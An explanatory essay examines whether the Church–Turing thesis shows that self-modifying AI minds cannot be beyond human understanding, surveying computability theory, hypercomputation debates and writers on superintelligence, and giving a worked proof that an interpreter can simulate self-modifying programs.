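# Does the Church–Turing thesis rule out AI minds that humans cannot understand?

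## What a Turing machine is and what the Church–Turing thesis says

The Church–Turing thesis is a claim about the limits of calculation by rule. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed it independently in 1936, before electronic computers existed, and computer scientists still rely on it when they call a problem computable or uncomputable. Some people also use it to argue that an AI could not keep rewriting its own program until no human could follow how it thinks. They say that such a machine would have to compute more than any computer can, and that the thesis makes this impossible or even meaningless.

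The objection conflates two questions, whether an AI that people cannot understand must do something an ordinary computer cannot, and whether the thesis shows that the idea of a mind beyond human understanding is incoherent. These questions can have different answers. If an ordinary computer could run a program that nobody will ever understand, the thesis could be true and still have no bearing on whether such an AI is possible. The objection therefore depends largely on what the thesis covers, which is less than many people who cite it suppose.

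### Turing's machine

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing started from a person doing sums on paper. He reduced the activity to an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal conditions, now called states. At each step, the machine follows a fixed table of rules based on its current state and the symbol under the head. It writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and either changes state or stays in the same one.

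Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 by turns for ever. With the states renamed q1 to q4, its whole table is this:

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | print 0, move right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | move right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | print 1, move right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | move right | q1 |

The machine starts in q1 on a blank tape. It prints 0, moves right two squares, prints 1, moves right two squares, and returns to q1, where the cycle repeats. Turing left every other square empty so that longer calculations would have room for rough notes.

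He then showed how to turn any such table into a number. Each state, symbol and movement is coded as digits. The top row of the table above becomes 3133253117, and the four rows together make a 47-digit integer. So one machine's rules can be written on another machine's tape as data.

The universal machine's tape begins with the coded table of some other machine, M. The universal machine keeps a running record of M: the contents of M's tape, the square M is reading, and M's current state. At each step it finds the rule in the coded table that matches the record, writes out M's next situation, and repeats. With a different code at the start of the tape, the same hardware does a different job, as a laptop does with a new program. Because the instructions are on a tape that the machine can also write on, an engineer can design a system in which a program changes its own instructions as it runs.

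A universal machine can be simple. The philosopher Jack Copeland's 1997 paper *The Broad Conception of Computation* mentions one by Marvin Minsky that needs only four symbols and 28 instructions. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Almost every general-purpose programming language qualifies. No physical computer strictly does, because its memory is finite, but people usually ignore that limit.

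### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, such as the machine that prints 0 and 1. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. No Turing machine can do this, and the usual proof is short. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives it in roughly this form.

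Suppose there were such a method, written as a program H. Use it to build another program, Q, which takes the code of any program P as its input. Q first runs H to find out whether P would halt if someone gave P its own code as input. If the result is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the result is no, Q halts at once. In other words:

Q halts on P if and only if P does not halt on P.

This holds for every program P, and Q is a program. Putting Q in place of P gives:

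Q halts on Q if and only if Q does not halt on Q.

That is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The result rules out a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. People can still settle particular cases, as with the 0-and-1 printer. Hamkins and Nenu trace the difficulty to programs that run on without ever repeating themselves. If a program halts, running it for long enough will reveal this, and an observer can detect a program stuck in an exactly repeating loop. But consider a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

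Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the proof that no machine can solve it in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the proof. Turing's machines are meant to go on printing digits for ever, so the question of halting doesn't arise. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem is so close to the halting problem that Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say he "essentially" proved the result. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

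The halting function has the value 1 for a program that halts and 0 for one that does not. It is well defined, but no Turing machine computes it. The same is true of most functions. Every Turing machine has its own code number, so there are no more Turing machines than whole numbers, and Georg Cantor's methods show that there are vastly more functions than whole numbers.

### What Church and Turing claimed in 1936

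The thesis itself concerns what logicians call an effective procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry by Copeland that he last revised substantially in 2023, sets four conditions:

- the procedure consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps;
- a human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil;
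- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication is an effective procedure. Guessing a good opening for a novel is not.

Church proposed that the functions of positive integers that people can calculate in this way are exactly the "recursive" functions, a class that logicians had already defined mathematically. Turing claimed that his machines can compute "all numbers which could naturally be regarded as computable". The two proposals look different, but Turing sketched a proof in an appendix to his paper that they are equivalent, which is why the thesis is named after both men. According to the thesis, if a person can compute a function by an effective procedure, a Turing machine can compute it too.

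In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. Thousands of clerks did arithmetic by fixed rules for governments, businesses and research establishments, and Turing's machine is an idealised version of one of them. He devised it to tackle the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic has a proof. To show that no such method exists, Turing had to define exactly what a person following rules can and cannot do.

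Turing bases his main argument on the clerk's limits. A clerk can recognise only finitely many kinds of symbol, take in only so many squares at a glance, and shift attention only so far at a time. He also has only finitely many "states of mind" that matter to the calculation. Turing showed that one of his machines can reproduce the work of anybody with these limits. He also gave a version of the argument that doesn't use states of mind, since a reader might think they are richer than the settings of a machine. In this version, the clerk works from a written note with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. He can stop after any step and resume later from the note and the symbols on the paper.

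This variant, in which a calculation keeps producing its own next instructions, deserves more attention in arguments about self-modifying AI, because it was part of the case for the thesis from the beginning. The logician Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's account of mechanical procedures as correct "beyond any doubt", but thought Turing had overlooked that the human mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. His objection was about minds that do more than follow rules, so it does not challenge the thesis about rule-following.

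An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry surveys other evidence for the thesis: every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine, and every attempt to define effective calculability exactly has picked out the same class of functions, although the definitions start from very different ideas. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved. He called all the arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and later placed a closely related claim somewhere between a theorem and a definition. Some logicians, including Saul Kripke, have since argued that a proof is possible. Hardly anyone who works on the subject doubts the thesis in this form.

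### Two stronger claims under the same name

People often use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for much stronger claims. One, which Copeland calls the maximality thesis, is that no machine of any kind can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. The physical Church–Turing thesis extends this limit to every physical process, whether or not anyone would call it a machine. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. In the more careful wording of Copeland's Stanford entry, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

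Copeland argues that both claims are later inventions and that it is a mistake to read them into the 1936 papers. Turing and Church were writing about what a human clerk can calculate with a pencil. Their definitions agree, which shows that different ways of describing human calculation pick out the same functions, but this is not evidence about a device that works on some other principle. Copeland finds no text in which either man endorses the stronger claims, though he admits that there is also none in which they reject them. Whether the physical thesis is true is an open question about nature.

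He also argues that the maximality thesis is false if "machine" includes machines that one can describe but perhaps never build. His example is a Turing machine that accelerates. Its first step takes one moment, the next half a moment, the next a quarter, and so on. Since

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

it gets through infinitely many steps in two moments. To compute the halting function for some program, it writes 0 on an answer square and then simulates the program step by step. If the program halts, it changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, Copeland argues, the square holds the correct value.

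The philosopher Vincent Müller disagrees with nearly all of this in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2011). (A supertask is an infinite series of steps completed in a finite time.) He thinks Copeland is the one who has reinterpreted the thesis, to keep exotic machines from refuting it. Müller defends the traditional reading, on which the thesis covers any person or device that follows an algorithm step by step. He points out that Turing's paper opens by defining a computable number as one whose decimal a machine can write down, and that in a 1947 lecture Turing described "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" as synonymous.

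The 1947 remark is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Copeland's entry notes, Turing explained in the same lecture that by a machine process he meant one for the type of machine in his 1936 paper. Müller has a stronger case when he calls the maximality thesis a straw man. The thesis does not mention algorithms, so analogue devices, which work with continuously varying quantities, might refute it without contradicting anything that defenders of the traditional reading believe.

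Müller objects that the accelerating machine has no proper output. An infinite series of steps has no last step, so describing the steps does not settle what state the machine is in afterwards. One can add a rule that the answer square keeps whatever the machine last left in it. But under that rule, a similar machine that writes the digits of π one after another into a single square would have to finish by showing the last digit of π, which does not exist. Müller grants that the halting case produces no such contradiction, since there the square changes at most once. He has looked for a principle that would permit the halting machine and forbid the π machine, and has not found one. This does not prove that no such principle exists, but Müller presents it as shifting the burden of proof to Copeland.

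The dispute makes little difference for an AI that runs on ordinary hardware. A digital computer follows algorithms step by step, and both men agree that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a computer can. The dispute matters for a hypothetical AI that runs on something other than a digital computer. On Copeland's reading, the 1936 thesis has no implications for such a device, and anyone who wants to rule it out has to defend the physical thesis instead.

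### What "beyond Turing-complete" has to mean

A system is "beyond Turing-complete" only if it computes some function that no Turing machine can compute, such as the halting function. This is called hypercomputation. People sometimes use the phrase for a future AI when they seem to mean that it would be enormously fast or large, but greater speed or size would not let it compute such a function.

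A computer that runs a million times faster does in one second what the slower one does in about twelve days, but it can compute no additional functions. Adding memory does not take a computer beyond a Turing machine either, because a Turing machine already has an unlimited tape. As Copeland observes, a supercomputer can compute less than a Turing machine, since its memory is bounded. Running many processors at once adds no new functions, and neither do the standard designs for a quantum computer. Researchers disagree about whether quantum computers can solve some problems far more efficiently than ordinary ones, but this concerns only how long a computation takes. Copeland's accelerating machine can compute more than a Turing machine only because its speed increases without limit, which lets it complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. No finite increase in speed would allow this.

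The standard theoretical model of a hypercomputer is the oracle machine, which Turing introduced in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939. It is a Turing machine with an added black box that supplies values of some function that no Turing machine computes. If the box supplies the halting function, the machine can write down the code of any program and get back, in a single step, the correct answer to whether it halts. Turing did not explain how the box works or propose that anyone build one. As Müller notes, the device served a theoretical purpose. Mathematicians can use it to study which unsolvable problems would remain unsolvable even with an oracle. One example is the problem at the centre of Turing's 1936 paper, whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever. According to Hamkins and Nenu, this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so a machine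 with a halting oracle still could not solve it in general.

### "Strong AI" and "incomprehensible"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would, simply by running it, literally have a mind and understand things. Most people now use the term more loosely for an artificial system with a general mind at or above the human level, which is also its meaning in the argument about self-modifying machines. An engineer could build strong AI in the loose sense while philosophers still disputed whether Searle's claim was true of it.

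"Incomprehensible" is more ambiguous. Something is incomprehensible in practice if people cannot understand it with the time and memory they have, and incomprehensible in principle if they could not understand it even with unlimited time and memory. The thesis makes the same idealisation as the in-principle sense, since its clerk never gets tired, dies or runs out of paper. Truth tables, which test whether a formula of simple logic is true in every case, show how large this idealisation is. The method is effective by all four conditions above, but the table for a formula with 50 variables has about a million billion rows, and a clerk who filled in one row a second would need some 36 million years. People who argue that humans are themselves universal machines, and so could understand whatever a machine thinks, are assuming that humans have that much time.

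## The argument that no machine mind can be beyond human understanding

To get from the Church–Turing thesis to a claim about minds, someone has to connect what people can calculate with what they can understand. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Whatever an AI does, and however often it rewrites itself, a Turing machine can compute it.
2. A person with enough patience and paper can carry out anything that a Turing machine can.
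3. Anyone who can carry out a computation can come to understand it. So an AI beyond human understanding would have to compute something that no Turing machine can.
4. The Church–Turing thesis rules out computing beyond Turing machines, so the notion of such an AI is incoherent.

This is the universality argument. The conclusion inside premise 3 follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Suppose some mind is beyond human understanding. By premise 3, nobody could carry out its computation, even with unlimited paper. By premise 2, people could carry out any computation that a Turing machine could. So the mind must be doing something that no Turing machine can do. By premise 1, no AI does that, so no AI mind is beyond human understanding.

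The first three premises are therefore enough to show that no AI is beyond human understanding. Premise 4 adds only the claim of incoherence, and it is the weakest of the four. Ruling out every possible device requires the physical Church–Turing thesis, and even that would show only that the device is impossible, not that it is incoherent. Travelling faster than light is physically impossible, but people know what it would mean. Turing's oracle machine is likewise clearly defined, whether or not anyone could build one.

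A proof supports premise 1 for programs that modify their own code. Premise 2 is hard to dispute if "can" allows for unlimited time, since Turing designed his machine to imitate a person with a pencil. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, because a person might follow every step of a calculation without understanding what it is for. Even if the argument is sound, an AI could still be incomprehensible in practice, because the argument assumes unlimited time and paper.

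### People who think nothing is beyond us

An early version of this argument appeared on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had claimed that future superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be beyond our comprehension. Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL*, replied that many people seem to be universal Turing machines, "or capable of acting that way". He therefore found it hard to see how the universe could produce a problem people could not comprehend, apart from why it exists. Powers might think faster and remember more, but he compared this to the difference between an old PC and a newer one. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no evidence of such a difference between humans and anything above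 them.

Sullivan comes close to holding the first three premises but doesn't hold the fourth. He says minds beyond our understanding are possible, but compares belief in them to religious faith because it lacks evidence. He also admits that some ideas may have too many parts for a human memory to hold. His "very vague thesis", as he calls it, is that all undamaged human beings, and other thinking creatures, share "the same area of comprehensibility".

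He illustrates it with a diagram from the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it contains some of them. If the tree is everything humanity has learned, a newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly add several more layers, but it would still be inside the square. This doesn't settle much, because a truth's place in the square guarantees only that it is true. The dispute is over whether a human could reach it.

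Two years later, in a debate about superhuman intelligence on the same mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Sullivan gave examples of things that nobody understands in practice. He remarked that he already heard people say no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he thought companies could already produce things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". This is consistent with his 1996 thesis, which assumes people have as much time as they need, but it suggests that the thesis guarantees little about what people can understand in an ordinary lifespan.

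The science fiction writer Greg Egan was more careful in a 2008 interview with an Australian philosopher for the magazine *Aurealis*. *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) reproduces the relevant passage. Egan says that his 1988 Amiga home computer could do anything his 2008 iMac can, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar" applies to minds and what they can understand. He says aliens with a billion years' start would have plenty to tell us, but he believes we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

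Egan's claim about the Amiga is standard computer science, provided the supply of disks is unlimited. His claim about minds is a conjecture, as he acknowledges. He bases it on the idea that people and aliens would think with the same basic set of general-purpose tools, which is a claim about psychology and doesn't follow from computability theory. So he holds something like premise 3 but doesn't derive it from hand simulation, and he doesn't accuse anyone of incoherence. His aliens are also trying to communicate with us. An AI that can't explain itself, or that nobody has asked to, would be a harder case.

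A reader who commented on the interview pointed out that equal computing power does not make two programs equally good at chess. Chessmaster and Rybka, two programs of the time, ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, enough to expect about ten points out of every eleven against Chessmaster. Another reader objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Egan can answer this second objection because he limits his claim to beings that have mastered abstract reasoning.

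The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His conjecture, explanatory universality, is that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A fully general AI would be a universal explainer too, so it could not understand anything that people in principle couldn't. To the objection that our brains may lack the capacity, Deutsch replies that computers can supply any missing speed or memory, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that claiming we lack some other capacity amounts to saying that part of the world cannot be explained, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

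Deutsch's defenders correctly point out that he does not infer any of this from Turing-completeness. A laptop is as universal as any physical computer, but it cannot explain anything without a program that can. Deutsch's argument depends on the separate claim that people can create new explanations without limit. He never equates following a program's steps with understanding it, so the objection that the two differ does not affect his argument. But the Church–Turing thesis also gives his conjecture no support. Someone could accept every theorem about Turing machines and still think that some explanations are beyond us.

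The charge of incoherence appears mostly in online arguments about superintelligence, where people often say that a superintelligent AI would be to humans as humans are to ants. Some who reject the comparison doubt that it is even coherent. They argue that evolution produced a universal learner somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that there is no further step of that kind. In their view, humans can learn to compute anything computable, with technological help if necessary, and no agent could grasp a concept that no human could ever grasp.

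An obvious objection is that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer. Defenders of the argument answer that nobody can teach an ant to use it as one, whereas people can learn to, and worked out the theory of universal machines themselves. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that universal hardware is not enough for understanding, since an ant could have it and still understand almost nothing. The argument then depends on human learning having no limit, which the Church–Turing thesis does not address.

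In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) reports that some experts regard the human level of intelligence as special because of the Church–Turing thesis, which he says creates an "equivalence between human level intelligence and a Universal Turing Machine". The thesis creates no such equivalence, because it covers only rule-following. Minsky's tiny universal machine can compute everything that a person following rules can, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a human. Yampolskiy does not conclude that the human level is a maximum, and the paper defends the possibility of superintelligence.

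None of these writers holds all four premises. The full argument combines Egan's or Deutsch's optimism about human understanding with a theorem-like certainty that neither claims.

### Whether human learning has a ceiling

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asks whether human intelligence is universal in the sense that the argument needs. He separates computational universality from a hypothetical universality of learning, which he defines as the level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He points out that people might build an AI equal to themselves, and that this AI might build another, without any of them being able to improve indefinitely.

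Hall also tries to exclude speed from his definition. Extrapolating from the historical growth of computing power, he estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times faster than a person. It could read an average book in a second and finish a college course in ten minutes. By Hall's definition, such a machine could still have exactly the same intellectual limits as a human, though most people would call it superhuman.

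Hall takes the case for a ceiling seriously. He observes that chimpanzees learn but could never build an AI even as clever as themselves. Early AI programs that extended their own stock of concepts, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, looked promising at first but then stalled. This experience all dates from before 2007, so it is poor evidence about present systems. A more general reason to expect limits is that a learner has to favour some patterns over others to learn anything quickly, and the more strongly it does so, the narrower the range of things it can learn well.

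Against this, Hall notes that people can get around some of their built-in limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians can represent one and predict its properties, and this gets easier with practice. The argument that persuades him most is about science as a whole. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their thinking and die, while the scientific community can try many different biases until one fits. He sees no upper bound on what the community can learn in the long run. That is a fair reading of the historical record, although a few centuries can't show that no bound exists.

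Hall is less confident about individuals. He suggests that the average human mind may be "just below the level of universality", and he puts the IQ that a research scientist needs at about 140. He bases this shaky figure on the observation that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and he admits that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. People generally credit Newton and Einstein with seeing things that ordinary people could not have seen in any amount of time. If some people can never understand what others can, Sullivan's claim that all undamaged human beings share one area of comprehensibility is false, and "humans can understand it" has to mean that somebody can, or that science collectively can.

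Hall concludes that if human intelligence is universal in his sense, we could in theory learn and understand anything that any other universal learner can, and machines would differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". This does not follow, because improving without limit does not guarantee eventually understanding everything. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on grows without limit but never includes 3. Similarly, two learners might both improve forever and still understand different things.

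Hall mentions a mathematical result that makes the gap clearer. Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it, and Hall explains that it could not be complete otherwise, because any predictor that a computer can run misses some regularity. For example, given a program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, one can build a string by always writing the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit of this string wrong, but a second program can predict every digit correctly by running the first one and reversing its answers.

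Both programs can run on a Turing machine, so equal computing power does not guarantee an equal ability to learn. A person who was shown the second program could adopt it, so this does not show that people have a permanent blind spot. But the universality argument works only if there are no such blind spots, and computational universality alone does not rule them out.

### People who expect minds different in kind

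The three writers most associated with the idea of minds far above ours are the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky. None of them claims that an incomprehensible mind would have to compute things a Turing machine cannot, although people who make the universality argument attribute this strong claim to their opponents.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in more than speed, and he doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would ever produce human insight. In the 1998 debate on the Extropians list, he said that uploads, meaning human minds copied onto computers, would be only weakly superhuman if only their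 speed changed. He thought the eventual change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human.

None of the routes he expected to lead there requires computing a function that a Turing machine cannot. In 1998 he listed the routes from his 1993 essay as AI, the amplification of human intelligence, growth out of the Internet, and biology, and he added finely distributed computer systems. He ranked as second most likely the outcome in which no singularity happens, because people never get beyond existing software engineering and fail to manage the complexity. He was worried about programs getting too complicated to write, a problem that can arise even with programs that a Turing machine could run. His central claim was that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is milder than the claims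 people often attribute to him, since it is compatible with our understanding some of that progress.

Hal Finney developed that possibility in the same debate. He wrote that insects don't understand human society, but butterflies avoid people fairly successfully, and fleas and lice have thrived on us. Their behaviour embodies a crude model of humans that works for the few things insects need. So even if posthuman minds were as far above us as we are above insects, we might still predict some of what they did. The participants did not resolve how much. Near the end, Mitchell Porter joked that he had flipped a coin to settle the question, and that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible. Nobody in the debate had much evidence either way.

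Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) more systematically distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", somewhat as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

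The words "in practice" matter because Bostrom accepts, in a note to the chapter, that humans can solve any computable problem by carrying out the steps of a Turing machine, very slowly. He therefore grants premise 2 but still expects minds of a higher quality than ours. The advantages he lists for digital minds include features of ordinary computers, namely components ten million times faster than neurons, larger and better memory, and software that engineers can edit and copy. Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". Yampolskiy cites him as one of the experts who consider the human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis, but if Bostrom does think so, he doesn't treat that level as the highest.

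Yudkowsky (1996) first replied to Sullivan within a day, in *Re*. He imagined a man who has lost his visual cortex and can no longer picture or even remember a two-dimensional scene. Yudkowsky said the man could comprehend a painting by M. C. Escher, the artist known for his impossible buildings, "but only intellectually", as a problem about which constraints fit together. In the same way, Powers might casually invent things that would take a human with unlimited memory "billions of lifetimes" to comprehend, and even then only distantly, as a chain of causes. He thus grants that something like hand simulation could yield a limited kind of understanding. He said it was too early to discuss anything totally incomprehensible, which leaves open whether anything is incomprehensible in principle.

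In the 1998 debate he also said that, with computing power equal to that of a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. If he had to use a substantial fraction of the Internet of the day instead, it might take ten. Nobody funded the project, and there is no reason to think it would have succeeded. But he proposed running a superhuman mind on the computers of 1998, so he can't have believed that it needed hypercomputation.

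In his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky asks whether people who lived for a very long time would run out of new things to enjoy. He argues that a more intelligent mind can understand more insights, and that the range open to humans exceeds that open to chimpanzees by much more than the ratio of their brain sizes. He contrasts this with Egan's view that humans can understand anything understandable. In another essay, *Complexity and Intelligence*, he considers a Gödel-inspired objection to self-improving minds and measures complexity by the length of the shortest Turing machine program that produces a given pattern. He discusses self-improvement entirely in terms of what Turing machines do.

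Of these writers, Yampolskiy comes closest to invoking hypercomputation. He suggests that a new computing paradigm might get around some limits on how efficiently machines can solve problems, and his candidates include forms of hypercomputation that nobody has discovered yet. But he doesn't treat hypercomputation as necessary for superintelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had objected that no growth in performance will make an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that a system need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

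The disagreement is about how much programs can differ within the Turing limit. Egan and Deutsch think the important differences end once a mind can reason abstractly or create explanations. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that better-designed minds could keep reaching insights that humans would not reach in any realistic amount of time. They can accept the Church–Turing thesis, so citing it does not refute their view.

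### Minds that are strange without being higher

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale of intelligence that both camps tend to assume when they disagree about whether humans are already at the top. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

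If they are right, "as far above us as we are above ants" has no precise meaning, at least as a position on a single scale. People who call the comparison incoherent might welcome this conclusion, but it has nothing to do with computability. It also doesn't help the universality argument, because a mind could be hard to understand without being higher than ours on any scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such minds "strange intelligence". They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and to make surprising errors that few humans would make. Octopuses, whose goals we struggle even to identify, are stranger to us than dogs, and AI is stranger still because it shares neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. They think it plausible that the stranger an intelligence is, the easier it is for us to miss what it is doing.

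Their best example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people cannot see. Critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features that are really in the images but are invisible to us. On this interpretation, the program reasons sensibly from evidence that people cannot perceive. It does so on an ordinary computer, so an alien way of reaching answers requires no extra computational power. However, the example does not show that anything is incomprehensible in principle, because the researchers worked out that the features were there.

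They also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. That seems less certain than the rest of their case, because engineers can often fix a weakness once they know about it. A system with all its known weaknesses fixed might still reach its answers in ways that people find very hard to follow.

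## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Premise 1 of the universality argument is that a Turing machine can compute whatever an AI does, however often the AI rewrites itself. For an AI on a digital computer, this is a theorem with a short proof, and it does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, the mathematician Richard Elwes writes that every known computational system can do only what conventional computers can, although it is tempting to think that ordinary programs, neural networks and self-modifying code are different kinds of computation with different powers. He counts this shared limit as experimental support for the thesis, but self-modifying code doesn't need experimental support because the limit can be proved.

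### One interpreter for every version

The proof treats the program's text as data, as Turing's universal machine does. A computer running a self-modifying program holds both the program and the numbers it works on in memory. It follows a fixed rule, which is to fetch the instruction at the current address, carry it out, and go on to the next address. Rewriting an instruction changes the memory but not the rule. So a second program that keeps a copy of the memory and repeatedly applies the rule will go through the same steps as the first, however much of its own text the first one replaces. Programmers call this kind of second program an interpreter.

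Cook and Reckhow (1973) give a good small example in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*. Their machine has numbered registers that can each hold any whole number, an accumulator for arithmetic, and a counter that holds the address of the next instruction. Each instruction takes up two registers, one for the operation's code number and one for the number the operation uses. LOD 5 (code 1) puts the number 5 in the accumulator, ADD 5 (code 2) adds the contents of register 5 to the accumulator, and STO 5 (code 4) copies the accumulator into register 5. A code of 0 stops the machine.

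Suppose that register 20 holds the address of another register, and a programmer wants the contents of that other register. No single instruction does this. Cook and Reckhow get round the problem with a five-instruction sequence that overwrites part of itself. With addresses filled in and a stop added at the end, it looks like this:

| Registers | Contents | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1, 0 | LOD 0 |
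| 2 and 3 | 2, 20 | ADD 20 |
| 4 and 5 | 4, 9 | STO 9 |
| 6 and 7 | 1, 0 | LOD 0 |
| 8 and 9 | 2, 0 | ADD 0 |
| 10 | 0 | stop |

Let register 20 hold 31 and register 31 hold 7. STO 9 copies 31 into register 9, which holds the address used by the last ADD instruction. This changes the instruction from ADD 0 to ADD 31 before the machine reaches it, so the run ends with 7 in the accumulator. Without this change, it would have ended with 1, the contents of register 0.

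Cook and Reckhow also list an interpreter for such programs. It keeps the other program's registers in an array called MEMORY and has its own variables for the accumulator and the counter. It repeats this loop:

1. Read the code number at MEMORY[counter]. If it is not between 1 and 7, stop.
2. Read the number j at MEMORY[counter + 1], and add 2 to the counter.
3. If the code is 1, set the accumulator to j. If it is 2, add MEMORY[j] to the accumulator. If it is 4, set MEMORY[j] to the accumulator. The other codes have similar lines.

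Here is the example again, this time inside the interpreter:

| Pass | Instruction fetched | Accumulator afterwards | Counter afterwards | MEMORY[9] afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LOD 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | ADD 20 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | STO 9 | 31 | 6 | 31 |
| 4 | LOD 0 | 0 | 8 | 31 |
| 5 | ADD 31 | 7 | 10 | 31 |
| 6 | stop | 7 | 10 | 31 |

On the third pass, the interpreter stores a number in an array, like any other data. Its own lines never change, and it still ends with 7.

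The general proof has the same shape. Write s₀ for the starting state, meaning the contents of the memory, the accumulator and the counter, and F for the machine's fixed rule. Then after each step

sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ).

The interpreter starts with a copy of s₀. If its copy is correct after n steps, it is correct after n + 1 steps, because the interpreter applies the same F. So the copy is correct after every step, and the interpreter produces the same output. The program's text after a million rewrites is part of some later state. The interpreter is a fixed program that takes the original program as its starting data, so a Turing machine can run it.

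The argument also covers a program that writes a separate successor and hands control to it, since the successor's text is in the memory too. If an AI designs a new digital chip for itself, an interpreter can take the circuit diagram as further data and simulate the chip. The argument would fail only if an AI acquired a device that does something no Turing machine can do. Rewriting its own text would not produce such a device. Someone or something would have to build it, and physics would have to allow it.

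### Turing on rules that change

Turing (1950) addressed a version of this puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, and so should never change. Turing agreed that those rules never change, but said that the rules altered by learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. Presumably he meant that Congress can keep passing and repealing laws under a Constitution that stays much the same.

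One of Turing's examples is a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker. The teacher might supply this rule, or the machine might arrive at it by induction from experience. Either way, the rule is in the machine's store, like the ADD instruction in registers 8 and 9 above, and the machine can later replace it. His unchanging rules correspond to the interpreter's loop.

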